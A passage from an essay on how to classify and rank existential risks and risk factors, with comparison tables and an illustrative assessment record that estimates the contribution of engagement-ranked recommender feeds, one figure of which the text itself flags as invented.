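| Strict category and a list of factors | Everyone estimates the same thing | Factors may seem second-rate | Surveys and published estimates |
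| Broad category with subtypes | Slow routes stay in view | Readers lose the subtypes | Searching for dangers that others have missed |
| Ranking by expected impact | No harm gains or loses from a label | Needs estimates that are often guesses | Comparing grants once someone has traced their routes |

For most purposes, it is safest to keep a strict list of existential risks and a separate list of risk factors, and to rank the items on both together when money is at stake. Researchers exploring an unfamiliar technology can start with a broader search, which does little harm as long as nobody quotes the resulting list as a list of existential risks.

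Career advisers face a further difficulty because a person cannot divide a career as easily as a funder can divide a budget. An adviser might rank a risk factor below several direct risks for most people but above them for someone who already understands it well. The label "risk factor" does not show this difference, so the adviser should explain the estimate and the reasons for it.

### Recording a verdict

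Cremer and Kemp point out that the usual definitions don't settle how severe the loss must be, how likely it is to be permanent, or how probable the event must be before it counts. They also ask how to weigh speculation and the benefits of whatever causes the risk. An assessor can answer most of these questions on half a page. Here is a possible record of such answers for recommender systems.

| Item | Entry |
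|---|---|
| Harm | Feeds that rank posts by predicted engagement, as companies ran them in 2026 |
| Not included | One government or company controlling most of the world's feeds |
| Definition | Loss of more than 50% of the future's expected value, with the cause arising this century |
| Route | Contributing: hostile posts, then political division, then a poor response to a pandemic or war scare |
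| Estimate | About 0.03 percentage points, with a plausible range from zero to 0.2 |
| Weakest link | Nobody has measured how much political division raises the danger |
| Benefits to set against it | Feeds can spread useful warnings quickly |
| Verdict | Provisionally below the minimum of 0.1 points; a serious harm on its own scale |
| Reasons to revise | A change in ranking shifts polarisation by six points across a country, or feeds badly damage the response to a real emergency |
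| Next review | December 2027, or sooner if either of these happens |

If another assessor puts the contribution at 0.3 points, the two can compare entries to see why their estimates differ. They may agree about feeds but disagree about how dangerous a divided country is, which is a question for historians and political scientists, or they may have different values. More data on feeds would not resolve either disagreement.

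Before new evidence arrives, assessors should write down what would make them revise their assessment, because it is easy to explain away an awkward result afterwards. They should also mark which figures are guesses. The 0.03 rests on an invented figure for how much polarisation adds to existential risk, and if someone copies it into a spreadsheet without that warning, other people could cite it as fact.
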